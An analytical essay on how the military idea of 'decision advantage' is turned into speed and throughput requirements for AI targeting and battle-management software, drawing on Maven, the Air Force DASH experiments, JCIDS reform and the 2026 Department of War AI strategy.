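# How the rhetoric of decision advantage shapes requirements for military AI

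## What does "decision advantage" mean, and where did the idea come from?

Decision advantage, in military writing, is the ability to make better or faster decisions than an opponent. American officers and intelligence scholars developed the idea over several decades, and armed forces in many countries now connect it with artificial intelligence. They expect their commanders to gain this advantage from software that sorts sensor data and proposes targets or plans. Official papers also use two near-synonyms, decision superiority and decision dominance, with no firm distinction between the three terms. *LANPAC 2026 Panel Emphasizes the Importance of Decision Superiority* (2026), from the US military's news service, DVIDS, reports a typical recent use. At a May 2026 symposium in Honolulu, Neil Thurgood, a retired lieutenant general who is now a senior vice president at the arms maker Anduril,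 promised commanders "more timely decisions with more data".

The word "or" in the definition matters because a commander may have to choose between a better decision and an earlier one. Waiting ten minutes for a second drone pass, for example, gives the commander more information but delays action. Some official definitions require the better decision, some require the earlier one, and others require both, usually without explaining what to do when the two conflict.

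### From Boyd's loop to linked sensors

The emphasis on speed owes most to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who worked on fighter tactics and, after retiring, on a general account of how people fight. Boyd described combat decisions as a loop of observing the situation, orienting oneself to it, deciding and acting (the "OODA loop"). In the familiar version, summarised in Breaking Defense's *Army's New Aim Is 'Decision Dominance'* in March 2021, the side that completes the loop faster changes the situation before the other side has finished reacting to the last change. The slower side falls further behind with each loop and ends up responding to conditions that no longer hold.

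Boyd's own briefings put less emphasis on speed. Price (2024), in *Decision Advantage and Initiative*, cites a 1987 briefing on command and control in which Boyd called orientation the *schwerpunkt*, or centre of gravity, of the loop. By orientation Boyd meant the picture of the world that people form from their culture, their experience and the events in front of them, so two commanders looking at the same radar screen may see different situations. The purpose of operating inside an opponent's loop was to leave the opponent confused and mistrustful, which requires more than speed. Boyd also distrusted technical fixes. He complained that the military had responded to the evacuation of Saigon in 1975 and the failed hostage rescue at Desert One in 1980 with more sensors, computers and satellites, all feeding "one giant fully informed, fully capable C&C [command and control] system". Price thinks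 Boyd overcorrected here, since few Americans would now willingly go to war without their radar and surveillance aircraft. But Price agrees with the Boyd scholar Frans Osinga that people misread the loop when they treat it as a race to complete more cycles. Whether the loop is a good guide to war is a separate dispute.

The racing version spread anyway, and there is a serious argument for it. An interviewee in Defense One's *Military seeks to disrupt the enemy's decision cycle* (2010) reasoned that an "80 percent solution" will probably beat a better one that comes later, because by then the faster side has already left the position that the better decision addresses. The strength of this argument depends on what the missing 20 percent is. Moving first can justify a slightly worse route for a tank column, but a one-in-five chance of targeting the wrong building is harder to accept.

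A second source of the idea is network-centric warfare, the 1990s theory that a force fights better when a shared network links its sensors, commanders and weapons. The Department of Defense's *Joint Vision 2010* (1996) drew on information-age command and control for its four operational concepts, which included precision engagement and focused logistics. Its successor, *Joint Vision 2020* (2000), defined decision superiority as "better decisions arrived at and implemented faster than an opponent can react". It also warned that superior information does not automatically produce superior decisions, because a force also needs suitable organisation, training and command arrangements. Information systems, it added, create friction and fog of their own.

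The Royal Australian Air Force put even more emphasis on quality. Its 2007 operating concept had asked for "more informed and more accurate decisions" at a faster rate than the adversary's. The air force's *Decision Superiority* (2021), a reissue of a working paper from November 2008, calls this a good starting point but instead defines decision superiority as the degree of "dominance in the cognitive domain" that an organisation achieves through the way it makes decisions. It argues that Australia had already committed the money for networks and aircraft but still lacked people able to exploit them, and so recommends broad education, practice and a personnel system that rewards good judgement.

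Scholars of intelligence came to the phrase separately and put little weight on tempo. The Hoya's *Professor Discusses Book on Intelligence in International Politics* reported that Jennifer Sims, who once chaired the intelligence concentration in Georgetown University's security studies programme, presented her 2022 book *Decision Advantage* as an attempt at a theory of intelligence. In the passages quoted in Rocky Mountain Navy's *Book Shelf 25-2* (2025), Sims distinguishes intelligence-advantage, which is superior knowledge of the competition, from the broader decision-advantage, which is having "richer and clearer options than the adversary". In her account, intelligence is most useful when it lowers a decision-maker's uncertainty relative to the opponent's. On this view, a government could have decision-advantage even if it took a week to act on it.

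The US Army took up "decision dominance" in March 2021. Gen. John Murray, then head of the command responsible for modernising the Army, cautioned that the definition was still developing but described it as the ability to "sense, understand, decide, act, and assess faster and more effectively than any adversary". The Army's own write-up, *AFC's Murray talks leading modernization, decision dominance*, kept "faster" but dropped "more effectively". This is only a press office's paraphrase, but it shows how the quality half of the idea can be lost when the definition is shortened. A reporter from Breaking Defense asked Murray whether the Army was repeating Future Combat Systems, a programme that ended in 2009 after promising commanders who would "see first, understand first, act first". Murray replied that the earlier programme had failed partly because the Army fixed its performance requirements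 before it understood the technology. The new term has remained in use. AUSA's *Army Seeks 'Decision Dominance' Over Fast-Moving Enemy* reported that Lt. Gen. Joe Ryan, the Army's deputy chief of staff for operations, called decision dominance perhaps "our greatest lethality advancement today" and tied it to spending on new command-and-control systems.

The most ambitious expression of the idea is Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), a plan to connect the sensors of all the US services in a single network. Its slogan is to connect "any sensor to any shooter" (Vergun, 2022, *DOD Officials Discuss Advancements in Joint All-Domain Command, Control*). Defence officials like to compare it with Uber, Hoehn told Congress in *Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2022). The app pairs a passenger with a nearby driver, and the military network would pair a target with a suitable weapon. Gen.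 Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, described the aim as "dramatically increasing the speed of information sharing and decision making" (C4ISRNET, 2022, *Pentagon's JADC2 strategy focuses on approach*).

The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) divides command into three functions (sense, make sense, act) and borrows Boyd's language about acting inside an adversary's decision cycle. AI is meant to help speed up the commander's own cycle. The department also expected to need "predetermined, pre-approved, event-driven, bundled authorities", meaning permissions that senior people grant in advance and that take effect when a specified event occurs. Unlike a faster computer, these permissions save time by having someone make the decision earlier, without having seen the particular case.

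Definitions of decision advantage differ even around JADC2. The Air Force's definition, from November 2021, mentions situational understanding, exchanging information and communicating decisions, but not speed. Joint doctrine from June 2022 specifies decisions quick enough to outpace adversaries. Price, who quotes both, objects that a decision gives no advantage until somebody acts on it, and wants the definition to include seizing the initiative. The Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023) describes decision advantage as a "competitive condition" with five outcomes: understanding of the battlespace, adaptive force planning, "fast, precise, and resilient kill chains", resilient supply and efficient business operations. (A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result.) Because the term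 covers both missile strikes and office efficiency, it gives a buyer very little to measure.

### What an AI decision-support system does

With more sensors, militaries collect more data than their staff can read. Price cites a colleague's term, the "OODA point", for the limit beyond which the data are too fast and complex for people, who then have to rely on machines. These are usually AI decision-support systems, which analyse data and recommend targets or plans to a person who decides.

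Software of this general kind is old. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, using a fixed formula that always returns the same answer for the same inputs. Some decision aids did not need a computer. In the Second World War, British air defence used the "Tizzy angle", a rule of thumb for plotting a fighter's course towards incoming bombers. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) credits it with raising the interception rate to about 90 percent when controllers knew the bombers' altitude, and with taking several minutes off the time needed to set a course. This is a strong case for decision aids, since the same tool made the decision both better and quicker.

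A machine-learning system replaces the hand-written rule with patterns it extracts from large amounts of past data. In targeting, the inputs might be satellite images, intercepted communications and location records. A model gives each object a score, such as the likelihood that a shape in an image is a tank. Grossman and Goldman explain that the surrounding system acts when the score crosses a threshold. In a decision-support system, it shows a human a recommendation. Whoever sets the threshold therefore controls how many recommendations appear, and lowering it adds more doubtful ones. Other systems compare courses of action (proposed plans for solving a military problem), estimate what a given weapon would do, or allocate supplies.

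Nadibaidze and colleagues use the word "support" with some reluctance, because it presumes that the software helps its user. They see many cases where such systems seem to diminish the human role. One difficulty is that people often struggle to trace how a learned model got from an input to an output, which leaves them less basis for challenging its recommendations.

### From finding a target to assessing the strike

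US forces teach a six-step sequence for targets that turn up at short notice: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. In the fourth step, "target", staff choose the weapon and the timing.

| Step | What happens | Checks that belong here |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Sensors or people detect something that may be a target | Analysts judge whether it deserves a closer look |
| Fix | Operators pin down where it is and what it is | Positive identification |
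| Track | Sensors keep it in view | Operators confirm it is still the same object and watch for civilians |
| Target | Staff pick a weapon, an aim point and a time, and seek approval | Civilian-harm estimate, no-strike list, rules of engagement, legal advice |
| Engage | A unit strikes | Last opportunity to call it off |
| Assess | Staff judge the result | Damage assessment, including harm to civilians |

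Identification falls in the "fix" step partly because Italy insisted, in a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), that forces positively identify short-notice targets at that point. For targets planned in advance, much of the checking happens earlier. Under the US Department of Defense's joint doctrine, *JP 3-60* (2018), planners estimate collateral damage while they are still analysing which capabilities to use, well before anyone assigns an aircraft. Lawyers and other specialists support the process throughout. With a short-notice target, the same work has to fit between "fix" and "engage".

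The usual abbreviation, F2T2EA, doesn't list any of these checks as a separate step. Measuring the time from "find" to "engage" therefore counts time spent on careful identification as delay, just like time lost to a slow radio link.

*Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, which the US Air Force still cited as guidance in its *Support to Unit Level Targeting* (2026), warns that a compressed decision cycle brings more risk because staff have less time to coordinate. They may give less thought to fuse settings or the direction of attack, and may use whatever munition is already in the air. Commanders have to weigh the risks to civilians, friendly troops and compliance with the law of war against the risk that the target will escape or fire first if they wait. The joint doctrine's main advice for very urgent targets is to do as much of the coordinating and deciding as possible beforehand.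 It also lets the acceptable risk vary with the stakes. A commander in a major war might accept more danger to civilians to hit a weapon of mass destruction quickly, whereas a limited operation may call for slower and more detailed coordination.

### Three kinds of speed

People who praise speed in military AI may mean one of three things. Decision speed is the time from receiving information to making one decision. Throughput is the number of decisions, or targets, that an organisation handles per hour or day. Fielding speed is the time from a system's development or release to its use by forces.

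A pharmacist who needs four minutes to find a patient's record and two minutes to check a prescription against it has a decision speed of six minutes and a throughput of ten prescriptions an hour. If the shop hires a second pharmacist, throughput doubles to twenty, but each decision still takes six minutes. If the shop instead buys software that fetches the record instantly, one pharmacist can handle thirty prescriptions an hour and still spend two minutes checking each one. Fielding speed is how long the shop took to install the software after its release, perhaps a month or a year, and it doesn't affect the other figures once the software is running.

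Now suppose the owner demands sixty prescriptions an hour from one pharmacist. That leaves a minute for each, which halves the checking time however good the software is. In general, *n* people who each spend *t* minutes on a case can decide at most 60*n*/*t* cases an hour. With a fixed staff, a throughput target therefore limits checking time, even if no one writes that limit down.

Faster machines can thus give people more time to decide or less. Price records both accounts of an AI tool that US Northern Command was developing in 2021. Officials stressed that the AI would generate the options, which "a slow human" had done in the past. One of the command's development leads said that the human would now have more time to decide. Both can be true, and which one a unit experiences depends on how its commanders use the minutes saved. A large saving can also come before the decision stage.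 The National Security Agency's Real Time Regional Gateway, which reached Iraq in 2007, processed intelligence inside the theatre and cut delivery time from days or weeks to hours or even minutes, according to Grossman and Goldman. The US Air Force's *Air Force plans to add 'science' to the 'art' of war* describes a 2024 exercise in which analysts separately recorded the speed, scale and accuracy of the kill chain.

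Official documents often conflate making decisions faster with adopting software faster. In its 2023 adoption strategy, the Department of Defense wrote that new data and AI technologies let leaders "make better decisions faster, from the boardroom to the battlefield". The next sentence begins with "Therefore" and concludes that "accelerating the adoption of these technologies" is an unprecedented opportunity. The subject has changed from how quickly a leader decides to how quickly the department acquires software. A few pages later, the department promises to accelerate "deployment speed–measured in hours or days, not months or years", which refers only to how quickly it fields the technology. The "therefore" holds only if the software improves decisions, and installing it sooner cannot show that it does. The department's reason for expecting improvement is that quick releases bring quick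 feedback from users and testers, which lets engineers correct faults.

Gen. James McConville, then the Army's chief of staff, also linked faster procurement to faster operations in the March 2021 speech that launched decision dominance. He said the Army was going from a list of desired characteristics to fielded equipment in as little as three years, which let it think and innovate faster, and "as a result we operate faster". His example was an exercise in which troops engaged targets in tens of seconds instead of tens of minutes. The remarks that Breaking Defense reported don't explain how faster procurement would shorten engagements. Engagement time isn't a measure of decision speed either, since it covers everything between spotting a target and firing at it, including data transmission.

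Grossman and Goldman, who criticise the January 2026 US strategy for chasing the newest models, make a sound argument for fielding AI quickly. They hold that a working model in service is always worth more than a better one still in the laboratory. This argument concerns only how quickly a tool enters service, so it applies equally to a tool that slows strikes, such as one that detects a hospital near the aim point and holds the strike request for a second look.

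## How does a phrase in a strategy become a requirement for a machine?

Before a company can build software to provide "decision advantage", officials have to turn the phrase into tasks and numbers, usually in seven steps. The table illustrates the steps with an invented example, a tool that helps an air headquarters plan strikes.

| Step | What officials settle | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
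| Strategy | What the force should be able to do | Commanders decide faster than the enemy |
| Operating concept | How units would fight that way | The headquarters replans strikes during a mission instead of the day before |
| Requirement | What the equipment must do | Software proposes three workable plans within 60 seconds |
| Solicitation | What companies may offer | A prototype, within eight weeks |
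| Evaluation criteria | How the buyer ranks the offers | Half the points for speed, a quarter for accuracy, a quarter for price |
| Test measure | What testers record | Seconds from loading the target list until the third plan appears |
| Contract | What the buyer pays for | A tool that meets the 60-second limit |

The strategy specifies neither the 60 seconds nor the moment when the clock stops. Stopping it when the third plan appears leaves out the time a planner spends checking the plans, so a tool whose plans take ten minutes to check passes as easily as one whose plans take two. If the testers stopped the clock when the planner accepted or rejected a plan, the same strategy might favour slower software that explains its plans better. The people who write requirements and tests therefore have a lot of influence over what "faster" means, probably more than the general whose speech began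 the process.

Real programmes also skip steps or take them out of order. A unit may use a prototype for years under a research contract before anyone writes a formal requirement for it.

### The end of JCIDS

For more than twenty years, the US military set requirements through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). A service such as the Army or Navy wrote a lengthy justification for a new programme and sent it through layers of approval at the Joint Staff in the Pentagon, according to Inside Government Contracts (2025), a blog by procurement lawyers. The top layer was the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, made up of the services' vice chiefs and chaired by the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The council was supposed to confirm that the need was real and that the equipment would suit the rest of the force as well as the service buying it.

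Critics thought this took far too long. Congressional officials hoped to cut the requirements timeline from 800 days to about five months, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform*. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, told the outlet that the process added a lot of bureaucracy and very little value, because its reviewers "never met a military service requirement they didn't like". This is a worse fault than slowness, since a review that approves everything adds delay without removing bad ideas. Eric Felt, a former Air Force official who worked on buying space systems, pointed out that the most successful recent programmes had all been exempt from JCIDS. That is weaker evidence, because programmes with powerful backers may get exemptions more easily, and the backing could also explain their success.

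In August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to shut JCIDS down. A November memo from the Office of the Secretary of War, *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), describes the replacement. (The August memo has the same title, and the Department of Defense had since begun to call itself the Department of War.) Each service now approves most of its own requirements. The oversight council ranks a list of "Key Operational Problems" every year, and a new board, led jointly by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman, recommends which of them to fund. Another new body, the Mission Engineering and Integration Activity, runs experiments with companies to find solutions. From the 2027 budget onwards, a reserve fund can pay for solutions that work. The Joint Staff gets 15 days and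 one round of comments for the few documents it still has to judge.

All of this concerns how quickly the military fields equipment. Pentagon leaders told every organisation to ask whether it was accelerating delivery. They told the services to remove reviews and certifications that add little value, and to let acquisition staff trade some performance for earlier delivery. The memo does not mention decision advantage or call for machines that help people decide faster. The reform still affects decision software, because services now have more freedom to set their own numerical requirements and experiments have more influence on what gets funded. A measure that an experimenter picked because it was easy to record can end up serving as a requirement.

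A senior service official, speaking anonymously to Breaking Defense, agreed that the change removed a gate but called that gate "an important one for rigor". The official gave the example of the Army's rush to buy drones. If it buys small drones for use in the Pacific, commanders there will find that the drones can't cover the distances. The official asked, "Are we moving faster in the right direction?" Kendall and the official could both be right, because a council that rejects nothing may still let each service see what the others are building. William Greenwalt, a former Pentagon industrial policy official who supports the reform, thought it was unclear how the new experiments would account for regional commanders' needs.

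### A thousand decisions an hour

The XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that commands several divisions, went through these steps in nearly the reverse order. It developed its version of the Maven Smart System, the Palantir-built targeting and command software, through a series of exercises that began in 2020. Probasco (2024) reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* that after the exercises went well, army leaders adopted a new vision in which firing units would make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour.

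Dismissing a target counts as a decision, as does choosing one. The goal therefore doesn't amount to 1,000 strikes an hour, because a unit that dismissed 990 false detections and picked ten real targets would meet it. The distinction is easy to lose. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* described the goal as 1,000 "tactical decisions" in its text but as 1,000 targets in its headline. It also left out "high-quality". Quality is harder to measure than the number of decisions because someone has to find out afterwards which ones were right, and Probasco doesn't define it. At 1,000 decisions an hour, a cell of 20 people would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each.

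In April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up Maven with a broad aim, to use AI "to maintain advantages over increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". The team's first Army partner was a military intelligence brigade, but Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel in charge, was more interested in linking intelligence to operations. He found an ally in Col. Joe O'Callaghan, the corps' AI fires officer ("fires" covers artillery, missiles and bombs). Soldiers and engineers then worked in 90-day cycles of development, testing, feedback and release, timed to match the Scarlet Dragon exercises. About 70 percent of the money came through a broad agency announcement, an open call for research proposals, which let O'Callaghan set goals for each cycle instead of fixed requirements. Managers sometimes gave two vendors the same task to see whose approach worked better. Gen. Michael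 Kurilla, who commanded the corps, judged progress by how efficiently the corps handled targets, not by software milestones.

This way of working can help quality as well as speed. Soldiers noticed that one algorithm did worse when the weather changed, and they quickly improved it with the developers. On other occasions operators switched algorithms off because accuracy had dropped. If the requirements had been fixed in 2020, the two sides might have spent months arguing about whether the contract covered weather. But without fixed requirements, outsiders have little to check the result against. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2022 that Maven's managers had monitored their contracts successfully, but wanted them to document their methods more thoroughly. Probasco describes the 1,000 decisions as a vision and cites no contract or test threshold that contains the number.

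Officials and journalists have published several other Maven figures, which measure different things. In the first Scarlet Dragon exercise, passing the location of an inflatable tank from satellite imagery to a Marine missile unit took 743 minutes. Brig. Gen. John Cogbill said it took less than a minute by 2024, Army Times reported. Most of the time saved probably came from moving data faster, since a person would not need twelve hours to assess one inflatable tank.

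Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson reported in February 2024 that a member of the corps' targeting staff estimated handling 80 targets an hour with Maven, against 30 without it. This is one user's impression, and it implies 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. GZERO Media (2026) repeated a later claim from Manson that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models and 5,000 afterwards. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites the same fivefold gain from Manson's book, which attributes it to an anonymous official, so the two reports shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Averaged over a day, 5,000 targets is about 208 an hour, well below the corps' goal, although "processing" a target and deciding on one may differ.

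The best-known comparison is about staffing. According to Probasco, roughly 20 people in the corps' targeting cell matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. The later *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) treats "20 do the work of 2,000" as an improvement that other military processes could copy. The gain is surely large, but the 100-to-1 ratio may overstate the software's effect. The 2003 cell was fighting a war across a whole country, while the corps was running an exercise. Company engineers also sat beside the soldiers during Scarlet Dragon, and Probasco doesn't say whether the 20 include them.

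A less famous test is more informative because O'Callaghan gave both time and accuracy for people and software working together. Algorithms narrowed down the data, and human analysts vetted the results. O'Callaghan told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the AI alone was 44 percent precise and people alone about 85 percent, but the combination exceeded 95 percent. The job took about 60 minutes instead of more than 320. If the result holds outside the test, it is good evidence that software can make targeting both faster and more accurate when people check its output.

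### The Air Force's decision sprints

The Air Force started from the phrase "decision advantage" when Col. Jonathan Zall developed the Transformational Model for Decision Advantage in 2022. The model divides command and control into 52 small functions, each consisting of a decision someone has to make and the information needed to make it. Thirteen of them belong to battle management, the work of directing forces during a fight, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. For example, "perceive actionable entity" means judging whether an object of interest should become a target, "match effectors" means picking the best available weapon for it, and "generate battle courses of action" means working out the rest of the operation.

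Zall wanted to give the people who buy equipment a reference point. The U.S. Air Force's *Request for Information (RFI) Transformational Model* (2024) told companies that the models "provide functional requirements for achieving Decision Advantage". It called for "robust, traceable, quantitative requirements" and for measures that would let officials compare different systems in the same scenario. A request for information only collects comments, without committing anyone to buy anything, but this one ties the phrase directly to requirements, which is rare.

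The service then tested software for three of the functions in Las Vegas in 2025, during two-week experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Company teams and one military team wrote tools during the experiments, and battle managers used them in simulated combat.

| | DASH 1 | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Perceive actionable entity | Match effectors | Generate battle courses of action |
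| Speed | Average decision time fell sevenfold with the tools | Machine recommendations in under 10 seconds | Machine plans in under a minute; people took about 19 minutes |
| Quantity | Three times as many valid solutions | 30 times as many options as people alone | No total published |
| Quality | Machine errors on a par with human errors | Accuracy on a par with people, though a general called some plans not fully viable | 97% of the best tool's plans viable; 48% of people's |
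| Time to check a plan | Not published | Not published | Not published |

In DASH 1, battle managers worked through a scenario with their existing tools and then faced similar ones with the new software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an account from the Air Force's own public affairs staff, reports a sevenfold gain. Some of that gain may come from practice, because everyone did the scenario without the software first. Practice can't explain all of a gain that large, but a second group that did the scenarios in the opposite order would have shown how much it contributed.

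In DASH 2, two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). That is around 300 per problem. One algorithm's recommendations were 70 percent valid, and officials said that a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 percent. At 70 percent, a batch of 6,000 would include 1,800 invalid solutions. A crew wouldn't read them all, because software can rank its suggestions and show only the top few. The validity of those few would then matter most, but the department didn't publish it.

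Maj. Gen. Robert Claude was more cautious about the same experiment. He said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that the tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took around 16 minutes to produce three, but that the tools' plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The mistakes were subtle, such as overlooking which sensor suits the weather. Catching such a mistake, unlike a blatant one, requires an expert with time to check the plan. Claude blamed the two-week coding period and said that a tool for real use would need longer to develop.

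The DASH 3 results seem to answer this criticism, but they come with many caveats. Henley (2026) reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that plans from the best tool were 97 percent viable, about twice the human rate. Col. John Ohlund, who ran the effort, explained the caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately took people outside their normal training. Most participants knew air operations, but they had an hour to solve problems that also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare capabilities. Participants worked under constant time pressure, with unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data. Both sides received about 20 pages of background material, which people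 often forgot or misremembered.

The company behind the best tool had also prepared that material for its software, cleaning up every spreadsheet and translating the written guidance. Headquarters staff would have to do the same work in a war, or pay someone to do it, and the one-minute figure doesn't appear to include it. The 97 percent is also the best score among several tools, and a top score is usually partly due to luck. The Air Force published no scores for the others. The experiment also didn't fully test the sort of mistake Claude had described, because the simulation couldn't handle weather properly and organisers introduced its effects by hand, for instance by closing an airfield.

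The comparison still has some value. People in war do face unfamiliar problems while tired, and a 48 percent viability rate suggests that human planning under pressure is a poor standard to judge the tools against. But DASH 3 can't show how the tools compare with an experienced staff planning an ordinary strike. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of the 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

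The measures also changed between sprints. The sevenfold figure from DASH 1 is based on the average decision time of people and software together, so it should include whatever checking the crews did. The headline times from DASH 2 and 3 cover only how long the machine took to produce its output. The Air Force hasn't published how long people needed to check a plan, how often they caught a bad one, or whether the plans they chose succeeded in the simulated fight. If checking took ten minutes in DASH 3, and the human planners' 19 minutes already included their own checks, the saving would be about eight minutes instead of eighteen.

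Later experiments provided some of this information. In May 2026 the Air Force combined tools for all three functions and brought in members of the Space Force. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports that one captain's team had previously needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single tasking and could complete five or six in that time with the software. Finished taskings are a better measure than machine output because they include the crew's work, but these figures are one officer's recollection. At a more recent sprint, software recorded how crews carried out each trial while human-performance researchers studied the mental demands of the job. The public account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley), contains no figures for viability or checking time.

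These omissions matter because the sprints are meant to shape what the Air Force buys. After DASH 1, Henley wrote that the software requirements it produced "will find their way into future C2 [command and control] requirements." If machine response time is the only measure that makes it into a solicitation, companies will compete on it.

### Did the phrase cause the requirement?

A military with more data than it can read would want faster software even if nobody had coined the phrase "decision advantage", and its officials could then use the phrase to justify the purchase. So although the phrase and requirements for speed often appear together, the phrase did not necessarily produce the requirements.

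To show that the rhetoric caused a requirement, a researcher would want evidence that the rhetoric came first, and preferably a document that derives the requirement from it. The content of the requirement also helps, because each rival explanation would lead us to expect a somewhat different machine.

Data overload is the best documented rival to decision advantage as a reason to buy military AI. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Cukor said that before Maven, staff spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. A buyer with this problem needs a filter, and would measure how much of the material is reviewed and how many important objects the filter misses.

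Staff shortages lead to a slightly different measure, how much work each person can do at the same quality. The comparison of 20 people with 2,000 uses this measure, which can improve without any individual decision being made sooner.

If a requirement for speed comes from a real threat, its time limit should be traceable to the enemy. For example, if a missile launcher drives away ten minutes after firing, the force has ten minutes to find and hit it, regardless of rhetoric. A requirement that comes from vendor marketing might match one company's existing product. If the requirement comes from rhetoric, one would expect demands for speed even in tasks with no deadline, and a willingness to accept worse decisions to get it.

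By these standards, "decision advantage" had little to do with Maven's original design. Feinberg used the phrase in March 2026 when ordering officials to make the system a program of record, meaning one with its own permanent line in the defence budget. In the memo, which DefenseScoop obtained and reported in *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026), Feinberg wrote that this would help Maven become something that "reliably delivers decision advantage across all domains". The Pentagon had already signed a $480 million contract with Palantir in May 2024 and raised its ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion a year later. Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco.

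The phrase may still have helped to secure the permanent funding, which DefenseScoop (2026) reported was due by the end of September, but there were other reasons for the funding too. Probasco told DefenseScoop that the new status was a signal to the services to take care of training and maintenance. She also thought Palantir had wanted it, since it was presumably good for business. A company's interest in a decision doesn't prove that the company caused it, but it is a reason to ask who supplied the arguments. Some of Maven's contractors worked at a loss in the early years. Probasco's interviewees attributed this partly to a sense of mission, though a company hoping for a large contract later might do the same.

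The goal of 1,000 decisions an hour probably came more from the exercises than from any strategy. Army leaders adopted it after seeing what 20 people could do. A goal based on the threat would start with an estimate of how many targets an enemy would present in an hour, and Probasco reports no such estimate.

DASH is the strongest case for rhetoric shaping requirements. The phrase "decision advantage" is in the names of the model and the sprints, and the Air Force told companies in writing that its requirements were for achieving it. In 2026 Ohlund explained the work by citing a campaign plan that "demands that we make better, timelier decisions", as Henley reported. The published results also fit, since they emphasise speed and the number of options. Researchers collected data on operators' workload in DASH 2, but the Department of War gave no workload figures, which a programme mainly about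 overload would presumably put first. This evidence is only suggestive, because press officers like dramatic numbers. Overload was also a real concern. After sitting at a battle manager's screen during DASH 3, Claude told Breaking Defense that it was "an eye-opening experience" to see how much information the operators had to handle.

The connection between rhetoric and requirements is harder to find at the top of the Pentagon. According to CSIS, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in April 2025 that the department still hadn't specified concrete goals for the JADC2 network or tracked progress towards them. Meanwhile, officers in North Carolina and Las Vegas had been setting their own numerical targets. The most convincing evidence that rhetoric changed a requirement would be a time limit that got shorter between drafts written before and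 after a new strategy, with no new study of threats or staffing to explain the change.

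## What do American strategies and solicitations ask for?

The Pentagon's broadest demands for AI come from the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), a six-page memo that Hegseth signed on 9 January. The phrase "decision advantage" doesn't appear in its public text. Hegseth wrote of "Military AI Dominance" instead, and the speed he demanded is mostly how fast the department puts software into service. Only one of the metrics he ordered, "operational cycle-time", might measure how quickly commanders decide, and he didn't define it.

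Most of the early work falls to seven "pace-setting projects". Three are for fighting. In Swarm Forge, combat units and technology companies compete to find new ways to use AI. Agent Network supplies battle staffs with AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and Ender's Foundry speeds up simulations. Open Arsenal is supposed to turn intelligence about enemy technology "into weapons in hours not years", while Project Grant is meant to make deterrence less static. GenAI.mil gives the department's three million staff access to commercial chatbots, and Enterprise Agents automates office work. Each project has one accountable leader and reports progress monthly to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research and engineering. Hegseth wanted a first demonstration by actual users within six months, by about 9 July.

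Hegseth attached an order to most of the memo's claims:

| Claim | What Hegseth ordered | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| "Speed wins" | Monthly reports on deployment velocity and operational cycle time | When each clock starts and stops |
| Old models put troops at a disadvantage | A delivery schedule that allows deployment within 30 days of public release | Whether "deployed" means on one network or on all of them |
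| Competition beats central planning | Funding decided mainly by usage and mission impact | How to measure mission impact |
| Models must answer truthfully, without ideological "tuning" | Benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days | What counts as an objective answer |
| Vendors shouldn't limit lawful military uses | "Any lawful use" wording in AI service contracts within 180 days | Whether the department's own stricter policies still apply |

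### "Speed wins"

Hegseth argued that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

The race in the memo is mostly about learning. As in 2023, the department expected quick releases to bring quick feedback, which would improve its tools. To enforce this pace, Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which coordinates the department's AI work, to measure "deployment velocity and operational cycle-time" for every pace-setting project. He also gave each service and command 30 days to name at least three projects to follow the first seven. The CDAO ranks these additional projects "by speed and impact".

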